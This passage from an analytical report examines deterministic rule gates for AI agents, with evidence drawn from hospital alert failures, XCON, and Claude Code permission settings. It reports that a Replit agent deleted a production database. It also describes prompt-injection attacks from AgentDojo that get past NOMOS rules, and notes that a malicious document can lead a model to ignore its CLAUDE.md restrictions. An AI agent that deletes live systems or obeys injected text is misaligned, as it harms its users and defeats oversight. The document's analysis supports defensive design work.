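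NOMOS's compiler detected the mismatch and replaced the condition with a wider one. The new rule blocks calls to those tools when the user never named the target, such as a channel or a person. All 15 attacks that had succeeded now failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. People often ask a workplace assistant for tasks such as summarising an article that a colleague has posted and sending the summary to the team. The agent has to get the article's address from messages, which is also how an attacker's link would reach it. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning cannot remove this loss of completed tasks while the rule admits only targets that the user has named.

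Even a gate without a learned model has to interpret the user's messages. NOMOS does this by matching words. One of its conditions is meant to check that the user asked for a change, but for most actions it only requires that the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". It doesn't check which change the user wanted. In one travel test, a user asked the agent to send an email, and that was enough for the gate to let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had requested. In another, the user asked the agent to "add an event", and the gate blocked the action because the phrase contained none of the listed verbs.

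The gate made a similar mistake with numbers. A user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the user's request contained a 1 as a list number. A language model would probably not have made this mistake, but the mistake will stay the same until somebody edits the matching code, and anyone can reproduce it and find its cause.

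Structured data can be false too. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the victim an unexpected payment, which would make the attacker's account appear as a known one in the transaction history, and the gate would then permit payments to it. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new records, so the tests did not cover this. Yu and colleagues suggest tightening such rules, for example by considering the direction and age of past payments or asking the user to confirm.

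Allowing a model to supply some facts seems to preserve more legitimate work. ActGov, which does this, reduced the completion rate for ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the agent model. That range is for all four suites combined, so it could hide a large loss in Slack. The comparison with NOMOS is also rough, because the agent models differed and Zhang and colleagues developed their rules using half of the benchmark's attack cases. Still, the result fits Yu and colleagues' explanation for their own losses. A rule that tests only whether the user named a target cannot distinguish a colleague's link from an attacker's, but a model that reads the messages might.

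Restricting rules to structured facts seems worthwhile for a bank's payment agent but probably not for a messaging assistant. A company that wants a messaging assistant will have to accept facts supplied by learned classifiers and control how those classifiers change.

### Keeping an old version of the classifier

One way to control them is version pinning, which means keeping one version of a classifier in use until somebody decides to replace it. The company can then review a new version as it would an edit to a rule. With pinning, the company in the invented example could have noticed the additional 100 harmful actions a day and lowered the threshold before switching to version 2.

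Cloudflare's business customers can pin the bot-score model by leaving automatic updates off. Cloudflare's engineers no longer maintain or monitor the pinned model, and its accuracy may decline as internet traffic changes. Lehman described the same decline in ordinary software. Pinning also postpones changes without making them smaller. Cloudflare warns that the model's scores change instantly when a customer on an old version updates. The effects of several versions may therefore arrive at once. Cloudflare releases new models in stages, and *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes comparing each one with its predecessor on particular segments of traffic. A customer who jumps from version 6 to version 9 would have to make that comparison alone.

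A pinned model can still receive bad inputs. In November 2025 the fault was in Cloudflare's feature list, and the old proxy gave all traffic a score of zero. Pinning would have to cover everything the score depends on, including the feature file, but Cloudflare refreshes that file every few minutes so that it does not stay the same.

Some providers don't offer pinning. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a comment is, and publishers and online platforms have used it to moderate discussions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Perspective's maintainers said they could not notify users of every model update and that scores might change without an announcement. It recommends that providers number their versions and announce updates consistently, and that researchers record the date of every score and score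 old texts again before comparing them with new ones. Similarly, if a company logs the score and the classifier's version with each decision its gate makes, an investigator can later work out whether the rule or the score was responsible.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. A rule that blocks comments above a certain Perspective score will then have no score to test. It will block everything or nothing, depending on how its author handled missing values.

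Discourse, a program for running online forums, can use Perspective's scores. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the program's support forum, one contributor says that customers already use a language model to sort posts because it can adapt to each community's needs. Another asks, after the closure notice, whether to switch to general language models. If the new model only supplies a score, moderators can keep their rule but will have to choose a new threshold, because 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. If the model decides which posts to remove, it becomes an adaptive enforcer and no longer supplies a fact to a rule.

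## How people find out that a rule has failed

False blocks, where a gate refuses a legitimate request, are usually easier to notice than false allows, where it lets a forbidden action through. The person whose request was refused knows straight away and can complain. After a false allow, the agent carries on and the user may get exactly what they asked for. The forbidden action looks like any other in the records until an auditor, a victim or an accident draws attention to it.

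There are exceptions in both directions. An airline customer who cannot get a cabin upgrade may give up without complaining, believing the agent's explanation because it quotes a real sentence of the policy. On the other hand, people will notice if a production database is deleted.

### What complaints do to a rule

Suppose a company changes a rule only when it hears of a mistake. It loosens the rule slightly after each reported false block and tightens it by the same amount after each false allow that comes to light. The rule will settle where the two kinds of report are equally common, even if the two kinds of mistake are not. If people report half of all false blocks but discover only 1% of false allows (both figures are invented), the balance point is where

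0.5 × false blocks = 0.01 × false allows

At that point there are 50 false allows for every false block, although the company hears about both equally often. If audits raised the share of false allows it discovers to 10%, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1.

A repair often grants more access than the complaint called for. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators commonly work around a refusal by trial and error, which leads to many security mistakes. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, cite a finding that administrators solved 38.1% of such problems by granting too much access. The figure comes from online forums and mailing lists, where difficult cases are probably overrepresented. In one case, a file server's log recorded only "Permission Denied", and some of the administrator's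 attempted fixes opened files to more people than necessary. Once the complaint stops, nobody has a reason to look at the setting again, so the mistake can stay hidden for months.

Better error messages make repairs much safer. Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators six real access problems. The administrators introduced 27 security holes when they used the original logs, but only one when the logs gave more detail about the refusal. *Multiview* describes a tool that searches for repairs granting as little access as possible. In a test with 20 people, the tool cut the share of insecure repairs from 44% to 2%. The airline gate's errors name the rule responsible, which should help its editors in the same way. These aids make each loosening narrower, but they don't reveal false allows.

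### Hospital alerts that stopped without complaint

The best evidence on silent failures comes from hospitals, whose record systems use fixed rules to show doctors alerts, for example when a patient on a certain drug is due for a blood test. Doctors can override an alert, unlike a gate. But an unnecessary alert resembles a false block, because it gets in the way of legitimate work, and a missing alert resembles a false allow.

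Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the size of each failure by comparing the number of alerts with the number projected from normal periods.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
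| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A graph of past alerts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Immediate complaints |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An outside service that classifies drugs failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Almost immediate complaints |

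The number of patients affected was smaller because the same alert can appear several times for one patient. Four cases are too few for statistical analysis, but the two failures that produced extra alerts ended within weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years.

The thyroid rule suggested a test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have triggered the alert for their first year even if the rule had been updated. The number of alerts therefore fell only gradually, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code started. Adam Wright discovered the fault more than three years after the code change,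 when he tried to show the alert to an audience and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule in one day.

The lead rule had acquired conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, with no values filled in. The software treated such conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Engineers were supposed to record every edit by hand, but they had recorded no change to this rule since 2006. The automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened. They suspect an engineer opened the wrong rule by mistake. Somebody removed the conditions in 2011, again without recording it, so the rule was already working when the investigators found the gap.

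The software upgrade caused much more obvious errors, including reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 (38%) reported four or more a year. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the sites, while ongoing testing had found some at only nine. None of the officers was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

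The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. The published answer options also overlap ("4 or more times a year" and "1–6 times a year"), so 38% is not a precise figure. The officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about. The survey shows that malfunctions also happened outside the Brigham, but it can't give a reliable rate.

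*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of alerts from 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon and confirmed four malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had noticed. In one, a flu vaccination rule stayed off for two winters because the person who normally switched it on was on leave. Another at least doubled the number of alerts. Extra alerts are easier to see than missing ones, but doctors who see many irrelevant alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, so this kind of failure can go unreported too.

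### How an unchanged rule stops working

In most of these cases, nobody had changed the rule that failed. The rule referred to a code, a department or a service, and somebody responsible for that item changed it without knowing that the rule depended on it. Rules that use learned scores can also fail this way after retraining, but here changes to ordinary records were enough.

Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 cases from 14 American sites and sorted them by cause:

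| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 |
| New code or term that the rule did not include | 10 |
| Defect in the record software, usually after an upgrade | 10 |
| Fault while moving rules between test and live systems | 7 |
| Change in the values that a field could hold | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

In 31 of the 68 cases, the rule had worked at first and failed later. The other 37 rules had never worked properly. New codes, changed values and outside services account for 20 of the 68 cases. For example, one hospital's software began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds, which disrupted every rule that used weight in a calculation.

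Alerts appeared when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. Users reported 37 of the 68 cases, and they are much more likely to report an unwanted alert than a missing one. The collection therefore probably undercounts missing alerts, and these figures don't show that unwanted alerts are more common.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) shows the same difference in nine cases that it attributes to rules that mishandled a drug's route, meaning the way it enters the body. One alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine. The tests are necessary when transplant patients swallow the drug but pointless when it comes as eye drops. Doctors overrode the alert with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected it. User comments also exposed two other unnecessary alerts.

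Nobody complained about the opposite mistake, when an alert failed to appear. Another rule triggered an alert suggesting treatment for smokers unless they were already taking a drug that helps people quit. The list of these drugs included varenicline in any form. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and when the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list. Smokers who used the spray then stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check the list.

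### Which way a missing fact fails

The amiodarone and aspirin failures at the Brigham both began when software failed to detect a drug. The amiodarone alert was meant only for patients taking amiodarone, so it did not appear. The aspirin alert was meant for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking aspirin or a similar drug, so it appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already taking one.

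Whoever writes a rule for the airline gate chooses what happens when a fact is missing, because PRECONDITION rules block in that case and FORBIDDEN rules don't. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended refusal as the default in 1975, in a passage quoted by the Shostack + Friends Blog. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let them in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

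Even a gate that blocks by default, such as Amazon's, can let an action through because a fact is missing. According to the documentation for Cedar, the language Amazon's rules are written in, the engine skips any rule that produces an error. If the skipped rule permits an action, the action stays blocked unless another rule permits it, but if the skipped rule forbids the action, a broader permission may let it through.

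One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example. One rule permits connections to every part of a system. A second forbids connections to the administrators' part unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The developer assumed that the field would be false for outside connections, but the software leaves it out. When an outsider tries to connect to the administrators' part, the second rule, which was written to block them, produces an error. The engine skips that rule, and the first rule lets the outsider in.

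The author could avoid this by leaving the administrators' part out of the general permission and writing a separate rule that permits connections to that part when `viaAdminNetwork` is true. If the field were missing, the engine would skip that rule and block the connection. Cedar can also check rules against a schema, which lists the fields each request may contain, and warn the author about a field that may be absent.

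Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error in any rule. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might start refusing every request if somebody added a faulty 101st. The engine reports the errors along with its decision, so an application can still deny the request, or at least alert somebody.

Blocking can also hide a fault until an emergency. In another example from One Cloud Please, a rule permits logins from the main site, or from anywhere by an emergency account, but its author has misspelled the field that identifies that account. On normal days, logins come from the main site, so the engine never evaluates the second half of the condition. People discover the mistake only when the main site is unavailable and the emergency user cannot log in.

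### Looking for failures that nobody reports

Counting how often each rule acts is a simple way to find silent failures. At one hospital, a connection fault stopped an outside service from returning advice on imaging orders. Alerts dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the drop. A gate could count refusals per rule in the same way.

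Counting works less well when the change is gradual or the rule rarely acts. A ban on deleting the production database might go a year without blocking anything, whether or not it works. Kassakian and colleagues could apply statistical monitoring to only 154 of their 226 rules. It flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns an expert had spotted among those rules, but it also flagged 44 rules the expert considered normal. The expert's choices were also hard to verify. Of 21 suspicious patterns, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained, partly because each edit to a rule had overwritten the previous version.

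An audit can also miss failed rules because of how it chooses which rules to examine. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic that concentrated on those staff overrode most often. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so this was an efficient way to reduce interruptions. But an alert that had stopped appearing before the review began would have had no overrides, so it would not have been among the alerts selected for attention.

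To find false allows, somebody has to examine actions that the gate let through. Random sampling requires many reviews when harmful actions are rare. In the earlier invented example, version 1 of the classifier let through 100 harmful actions a day among almost 990,000 allowed ones. A reviewer who checked 1,000 allowed actions at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. A 95% chance would require a sample of roughly 30,000. Concentrating on risky actions, such as large payments to new recipients, would improve the odds, but only for risks that the company had already thought of.

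Test cases take less work because the right answer is known in advance. If the Brigham had checked every day that the alert appeared for a fictitious two-year-old with no lead test, it would have found the fault within a day. The test data do have to be updated along with the real data. A fictitious amiodarone patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old code and continued to trigger the alert, so the test would have passed throughout the failure. Replay tests check a proposed edit by running the new rule over past actions, but most of these faults arose without an edit.

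Another approach is to monitor what the rules depend on. After the varenicline case, Wright and colleagues recommended automatically notifying rule engineers whenever a known drug becomes available in a new form. A company with a gate could similarly notify its rule writers whenever a tool gains a new argument or a database changes its codes.

Finally, reports have to reach somebody who can act on them. At the Brigham, users often knew about malfunctions when the software developers and the people responsible for patient safety mostly did not. Hospitals also rarely told one another about malfunctions. Wright and colleagues searched the literature for similar ones and found only two reports, both more than 20 years old. Yet their later collection showed the same faults recurring at different hospitals and in different record systems. A published report of a silent failure would have given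 other hospitals a reason to check their own rules for it, even if nobody there had complained.

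## People who write the rules and grant exceptions

When someone notices that a rule is wrong, a specialist can rewrite it for everyone, or the person whose work it interrupts can add an exception. Rewriting the rule takes time and training, whereas adding an exception may take seconds, and people often grant their own exceptions.

### The specialists who maintained XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, used a program called XCON, originally R1, to work out how to assemble its computers. Customers chose from hundreds of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and decided where each part went in the cabinets. Although it was not a gate, it followed written if-then rules and never learned, so people had to make every change to it.

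Some of the rules were more intricate than the airline's basic-economy rule, which has one condition. One of them had eight conditions, and when all eight were true, its only effect was to make the program check next whether a panel had room for a certain module.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1979 | About 250 | First demonstration |
| September 1979 | About 750 | After corrections by Digital's experts |
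| June 1980 | About 500 | After a rewrite |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at Digital's American assembly plants |
| 1983–85 | 2,500 | Digital's own staff in charge |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital writing a successor |

John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, which could already configure simple systems. They then showed its results to Digital's experts, discussed each mistake and wrote new rules. The number of rules tripled in about five months, so the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts wrongly insisted that they had explained everything relevant to two parts of the job. They often remembered a requirement only when they saw the program violate it. Learning from mistakes this way cost fairly little in a factory, where somebody could correct a diagram before anyone assembled the machine, but it would cost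 more with an agent's payments.

Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after the program in its first year. Five would maintain the rules, three collect data on components, three organise how the plants used the program, and one manage the group. Each rule writer needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, a Digital employee, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. Digital later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system.

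Part of the work was deciding which complaints were justified. Plant staff filled in a form whenever they thought XCON had made a mistake, and between May and December 1980 they did so for about 40% of orders. The causes divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as entered, and a misunderstanding by the person who complained. So only about two reports in five called for a change to the rules. If the plants had been able to edit the rules themselves, they might have changed many that were correct.

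The 1980 rewrite took about four person-months and removed about 150 rules by cutting duplicates, replacing several special rules with one general rule and simplifying the method. The total then grew by 350 in half a year. Only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the complaints had exposed. The rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

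By 1987 XCON still performed well, but its rules had become very hard to manage. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day, even if each changed only once. Digital was writing XCON's successor in a new language meant to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993), who is not the Adam Wright of the hospital studies, cites a similar estimate from Digital that 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year.

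A gate's rules may not have to change nearly as fast as XCON's did. Digital kept adding options to the catalogue of computer parts that XCON had to keep up with, whereas an airline's policy on basic-economy tickets probably changes much less often. A company that gives its agents new tools every week would be closer to Digital's position and would need people who understand both the tools and the rule language.

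### Exceptions in Claude Code

Users rarely get long training before they change a rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command unless a rule in the user's settings already allows it. Users can write these rules themselves or add one by clicking "don't ask again".

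Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures, most of them from June 2026, on how far people had loosened these settings:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Those with a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Those with a rule nearly as broad | Another 43% |
| Users who had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
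| Interactive sessions that began with prompts switched off | 25% |

Anthropic does not explain whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. Anthropic also says "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, again without making the base clear. This growth suggests that the loosening was still under way.

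The 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that starts Python. A Python script can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so the rule allows more than it may appear to. If the agent proposes a command to delete a folder and the user has not allowed that command, the user sees a prompt. If the agent instead writes a Python script that deletes the same folder and proposes to run it, the rule matches and no prompt appears.

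The gate is just as deterministic after such an edit as before, because only its list of patterns has changed. Write *R* for the list of allow-rules and *A(R)* for the set of commands that run without a prompt. If the user adds a rule *r*, then

*A(R)* ⊆ *A(R* + *r)*

Adding allow-rules can never shrink the set of commands that run without a prompt, and it may enlarge it. After enough additions, the gate still applies its rules perfectly but stops almost nothing. A company with a thousand developers may also have a thousand versions of the allow-list, so someone who has read the rules on one laptop can't predict what the same program will allow on another.

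A user deciding whether to add a rule sees only part of what is at stake, because the prompt is an immediate nuisance while the harm it might prevent is rare and may fall on somebody else. Digital had a group that could reject a plant's complaint, but a Claude Code user who complains about a prompt also decides whether to act on the complaint.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of the prompts about individual actions. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that people approve most dangerous commands too. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may think harder about a plan than about a single command. They may also have more opinions about how to build a program than about whether to run a command that lists files.

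Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make prompts look bad. The figures also cover users of a programming tool, who probably edit settings files more readily than an airline's customer-service staff would. And they don't show how many of the sessions without prompts ran on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, where switching prompts off may be sensible.

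### Who can write which kind of rule

Claude Code's users can also write another kind of rule, such as "never touch the production database", in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. Users can write almost any rule this way, but nothing enforces it except the model's own compliance. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement.

In their survey of agent systems, Wang and colleagues recorded who was expected to write each kind of rule and what enforced it. Some of the products they examined show the pattern:

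| Rules | Usual author | Form | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | End user | Plain language | The model itself |
| Rules files in Cursor, a code editor | End user or developer | Plain language | The model itself |
| Claude Code's list of blocked commands | End user | Patterns | Deterministic program |
| Permission options in GitHub's Copilot CLI | End user | Command-line options | Deterministic program |
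| Rules in OpenAI's Codex | Developer | Settings file | Deterministic program |
| Rules in Google's Gemini CLI | Developer | Settings file | Deterministic program |
| Cursor's company-wide policy | Administrator | Settings | Operating system |

Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default and have to become developers to get anything better. Researchers have done little to help, since none of the 13 academic designs in the survey was meant to have end users write the rules.

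Two rows of the table contradict the stronger part of that conclusion. End users write Claude Code's list of blocked commands and set Copilot's options, and ordinary programs enforce both. Half of Claude Code's active users had also written allow-rules. Users of these tools can evidently configure a deterministic engine, although most of them are programmers.

The tools make it easier to loosen the rules reliably than to tighten them. A pattern can name a program, but it can't easily describe what the program will do. Someone who wants Python scripts to run freely can write that in a few characters, and the gate will always enforce it. Someone who wants Python scripts to run unless they delete customer data has no simple pattern for that and may end up writing the restriction in CLAUDE.md. If a malicious document then gets the model to ignore that instruction, the broad permission still lets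 the scripts run without the restriction.

### What users know and rule writers don't

A good counterargument is that users add exceptions because the central rules are often wrong for their work, and they know things about it that the rule writers don't.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to delete every `.tmp` file in a project folder. These files are usually disposable, but some people keep work in them. Whether the deletion is safe depends on how this user has organised this project, and neither a list of forbidden commands nor a more capable model can determine that if nobody has written it down. They cite a study in which agents that could ask the user for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than those that could not. By the same reasoning, a rule that limits the agent to reading files in one folder may be better evidence of what the user wants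 than a model's guess.

In one case from XCON's history, the people at the centre were plainly ignorant of how a plant handled incomplete orders. One of the main reasons for building the program was to add missing parts to such orders, but in July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained that this made XCON less useful. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled whatever it could while asking the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. A diagram that included parts nobody had ordered didn't help with this. The complaint shocked the developers, but they solved the problem in less than a person-month by having XCON configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing parts.

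Large customers caused a similar difficulty. When a customer ordered many nearly identical systems, a separate group at Digital wrote special guidelines for assembling them, which XCON could not follow. The developers left the main rules almost untouched and added about 100 rules that applied a customer's guidelines only where that customer's order called for them.

By that standard, many of the exceptions in Claude Code contain very little knowledge. A rule that allows one project's test script to run records that the script exists and that the user trusts it, which a central author could not have known. `Bash(python:*)` records only that the user works with Python. So the argument from local knowledge supports narrow exceptions much better than broad ones.

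Users also lack some information. A developer may know that a command is harmless in a test environment without knowing that the environment has access to live data. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a configuration of this kind, which let the agent change live systems during a development task. The people who manage the company's databases would have been better able to prevent this than the person approving individual commands.

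### Keeping exceptions within bounds

A company can let users add exceptions and still set a ceiling on them. The set of permitted actions is then

(standard permissions + current exceptions) − central prohibitions

Amazon's gate can already work this way, because a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. For example, a finance team might add permissions to pay new suppliers, while a central rule forbids any payment above $10,000. No permission the team adds can lift that limit. This works only if the team can't edit the file that contains the prohibition.

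Claude Code now has several limits of this type. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Narrow allow-rules still take effect before the classifier reviews an action, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as `Bash(python:*)`. Auto mode also blocks a category of actions called "hard denies", including sending code or passwords outside the company, even if the user asks for them. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

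These limits have gaps. Anthropic leaves the user's settings file unchanged, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who wants to do something on the hard-deny list can also leave auto mode or run the command personally. A classifier has to recognise the forbidden action, so the limit is less certain than a written rule about, say, the amount of a payment. Administrators can close part of the first gap by fixing the default mode for everyone, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees, who had previously relied on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands.

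Limits that are too strict may lead people to work around the system. Gusto, another company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that constant prompts had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A company that sets strict limits therefore also has to reduce the number of prompts. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only certain files and networks. The agent works freely inside and asks only when it needs something outside. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing also removes much of the reason for writing broad exceptions, provided someone has set the boundary in the right place.

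Expiry dates end exceptions that were once reasonable but are no longer needed. In Copilot CLI, a user can grant a permission for one session. For longer periods, a rule can check the date, as AWS's sample refund rule does.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens when it arrives. Suppose users in a company add ten exceptions a week (an invented figure). Without expiry, they will have 520 after a year. If each exception lapses after four weeks, they will never have more than 40 at once. But if the gate asks every four weeks whether to renew each exception, and users agree 97% of the time, as Claude Code's users do with other prompts, the average exception will last more than two and a half years (4 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 133 weeks). It would be better to let exceptions lapse without a prompt and have users ask again if the gate blocks them. Exceptions that nobody needs would then disappear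 without anyone having to decide.

Few products help users take back permissions they have granted to an agent. Wang and colleagues name only two that do, Cursor's company-wide policy and an agent called OpenClaw. Claude Code users can narrow permissions by editing their settings, but people rarely tighten permissions they have already loosened. None of the surveyed systems showed users how much an agent's permissions had grown during a session. Wang and colleagues propose warning users when a series of "always allow" clicks has substantially widened what the agent can do.

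Specialists could also use exceptions to find rules that are wrong. If thirty employees each have an exception to run the same test script, a specialist could allow the script for everyone and delete the exceptions, some of which are probably wider than necessary. The specialist would still have to check what the script does, since all thirty may want the same shortcut for the same bad reason.

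## Language models that draft the rules

A new maintainer of XCON needed about a year of training, but a language model can draft rules in minutes. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to write and test access rules for 228 software projects, which took about five minutes and at most $1.57 per project. At that price, a company no longer has to limit how often it changes its rules. It can have a model draft rules once for a person to approve, or rewrite them for every task with only a program checking the result.

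### Drafts for a person to approve

In the least adaptive arrangement, a person decides that a rule is wrong, a model drafts a new one, and a person decides whether to use it. AWS's service for turning plain language into Cedar suits this arrangement. In ActGov, a model also proposes rules after analyzing failures, but Zhang and colleagues have an administrator review the rules before deployment. The rules therefore change no faster than people can review drafts.

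The reviewer has more to catch when the drafts are poor. *AgentSpec* (2025) tested rules written by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. The 25 rules for a programming agent stopped 87.26% of risky programs that o1 had not seen, and the six rules for a self-driving car prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios. For a simulated household robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall means the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. But the paper describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be recall, so it is unclear what the 70.96% measures.

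Some of o1's rules were too broad and others too narrow. When asked to prevent damage from spilled liquids, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Its programming rules protected the configuration files in its examples but not similar files elsewhere.

Newer models usually write valid rules, but those rules often allow or refuse the wrong things. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to turn 375 written requirements into Cedar. At least 97% of each model's drafts were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of what they allowed and refused. The test was strict, since each model had one attempt per requirement and a draft failed if it failed any check. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. A much smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained on similar requirements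 passed every check on 46.9% of its drafts.

One of their requirements shows how such an error arises. A company lets its finance managers make payments in business hours and at no other time. The invoice also has to be approved, but requests from the company network are exempt from that second condition. A natural-looking draft treats the network exception as a separate permission:

- Required: business hours **and** (approved invoice **or** company network)
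- Drafted: (business hours **and** approved invoice) **or** company network

The draft allows a manager on the company network to issue a payment at ten in the evening, which the requirement forbids. Each of the two permissions looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer who only reads them could easily approve both.

### Drafts that a program checks

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) compared two ways of using the same Claude model to turn English sentences into Rego. The first was a single request. In the second, the model extracted who may do what, to which resource and under which conditions, and then wrote the rule. Ordinary programs compiled and tested the rule and returned any errors for correction.

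The structured method produced a correct rule for 50.3% of the 372 sentences, and the single request did so for 15.3%. Most of the difference arises because the single request produced code for only 77 sentences. On those 77, its rules were correct 74.0% of the time, against 90.9% for the structured method.

Some of the rules that the single request produced compiled without enforcing anything, which is worse than a missing rule because it is harder to notice. Of the eight attempted prohibitions, five contained no active ban. Such a file refuses the action by default, but it doesn't override another rule that permits it. Other drafts dropped a condition, for example by letting users see everyone's records instead of only their own.

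In this study, a rule counted as correct if it compiled, met style guidelines and passed automatically generated tests. The tests came from the same extracted elements as the rule, so a misreading of the sentence could make both wrong in the same way. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and suggest having a separate model or a person write the tests.

In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues let a program decide which drafts become rules. A new version of the company's policy document triggers a change, and the design doesn't require anyone to approve individual rules. The compiler works in four passes:

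1. PARSE splits the document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model which rules each clause calls for.
3. RESOLVE checks every candidate rule, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes the surviving rules to a file and records each repair and rejection.

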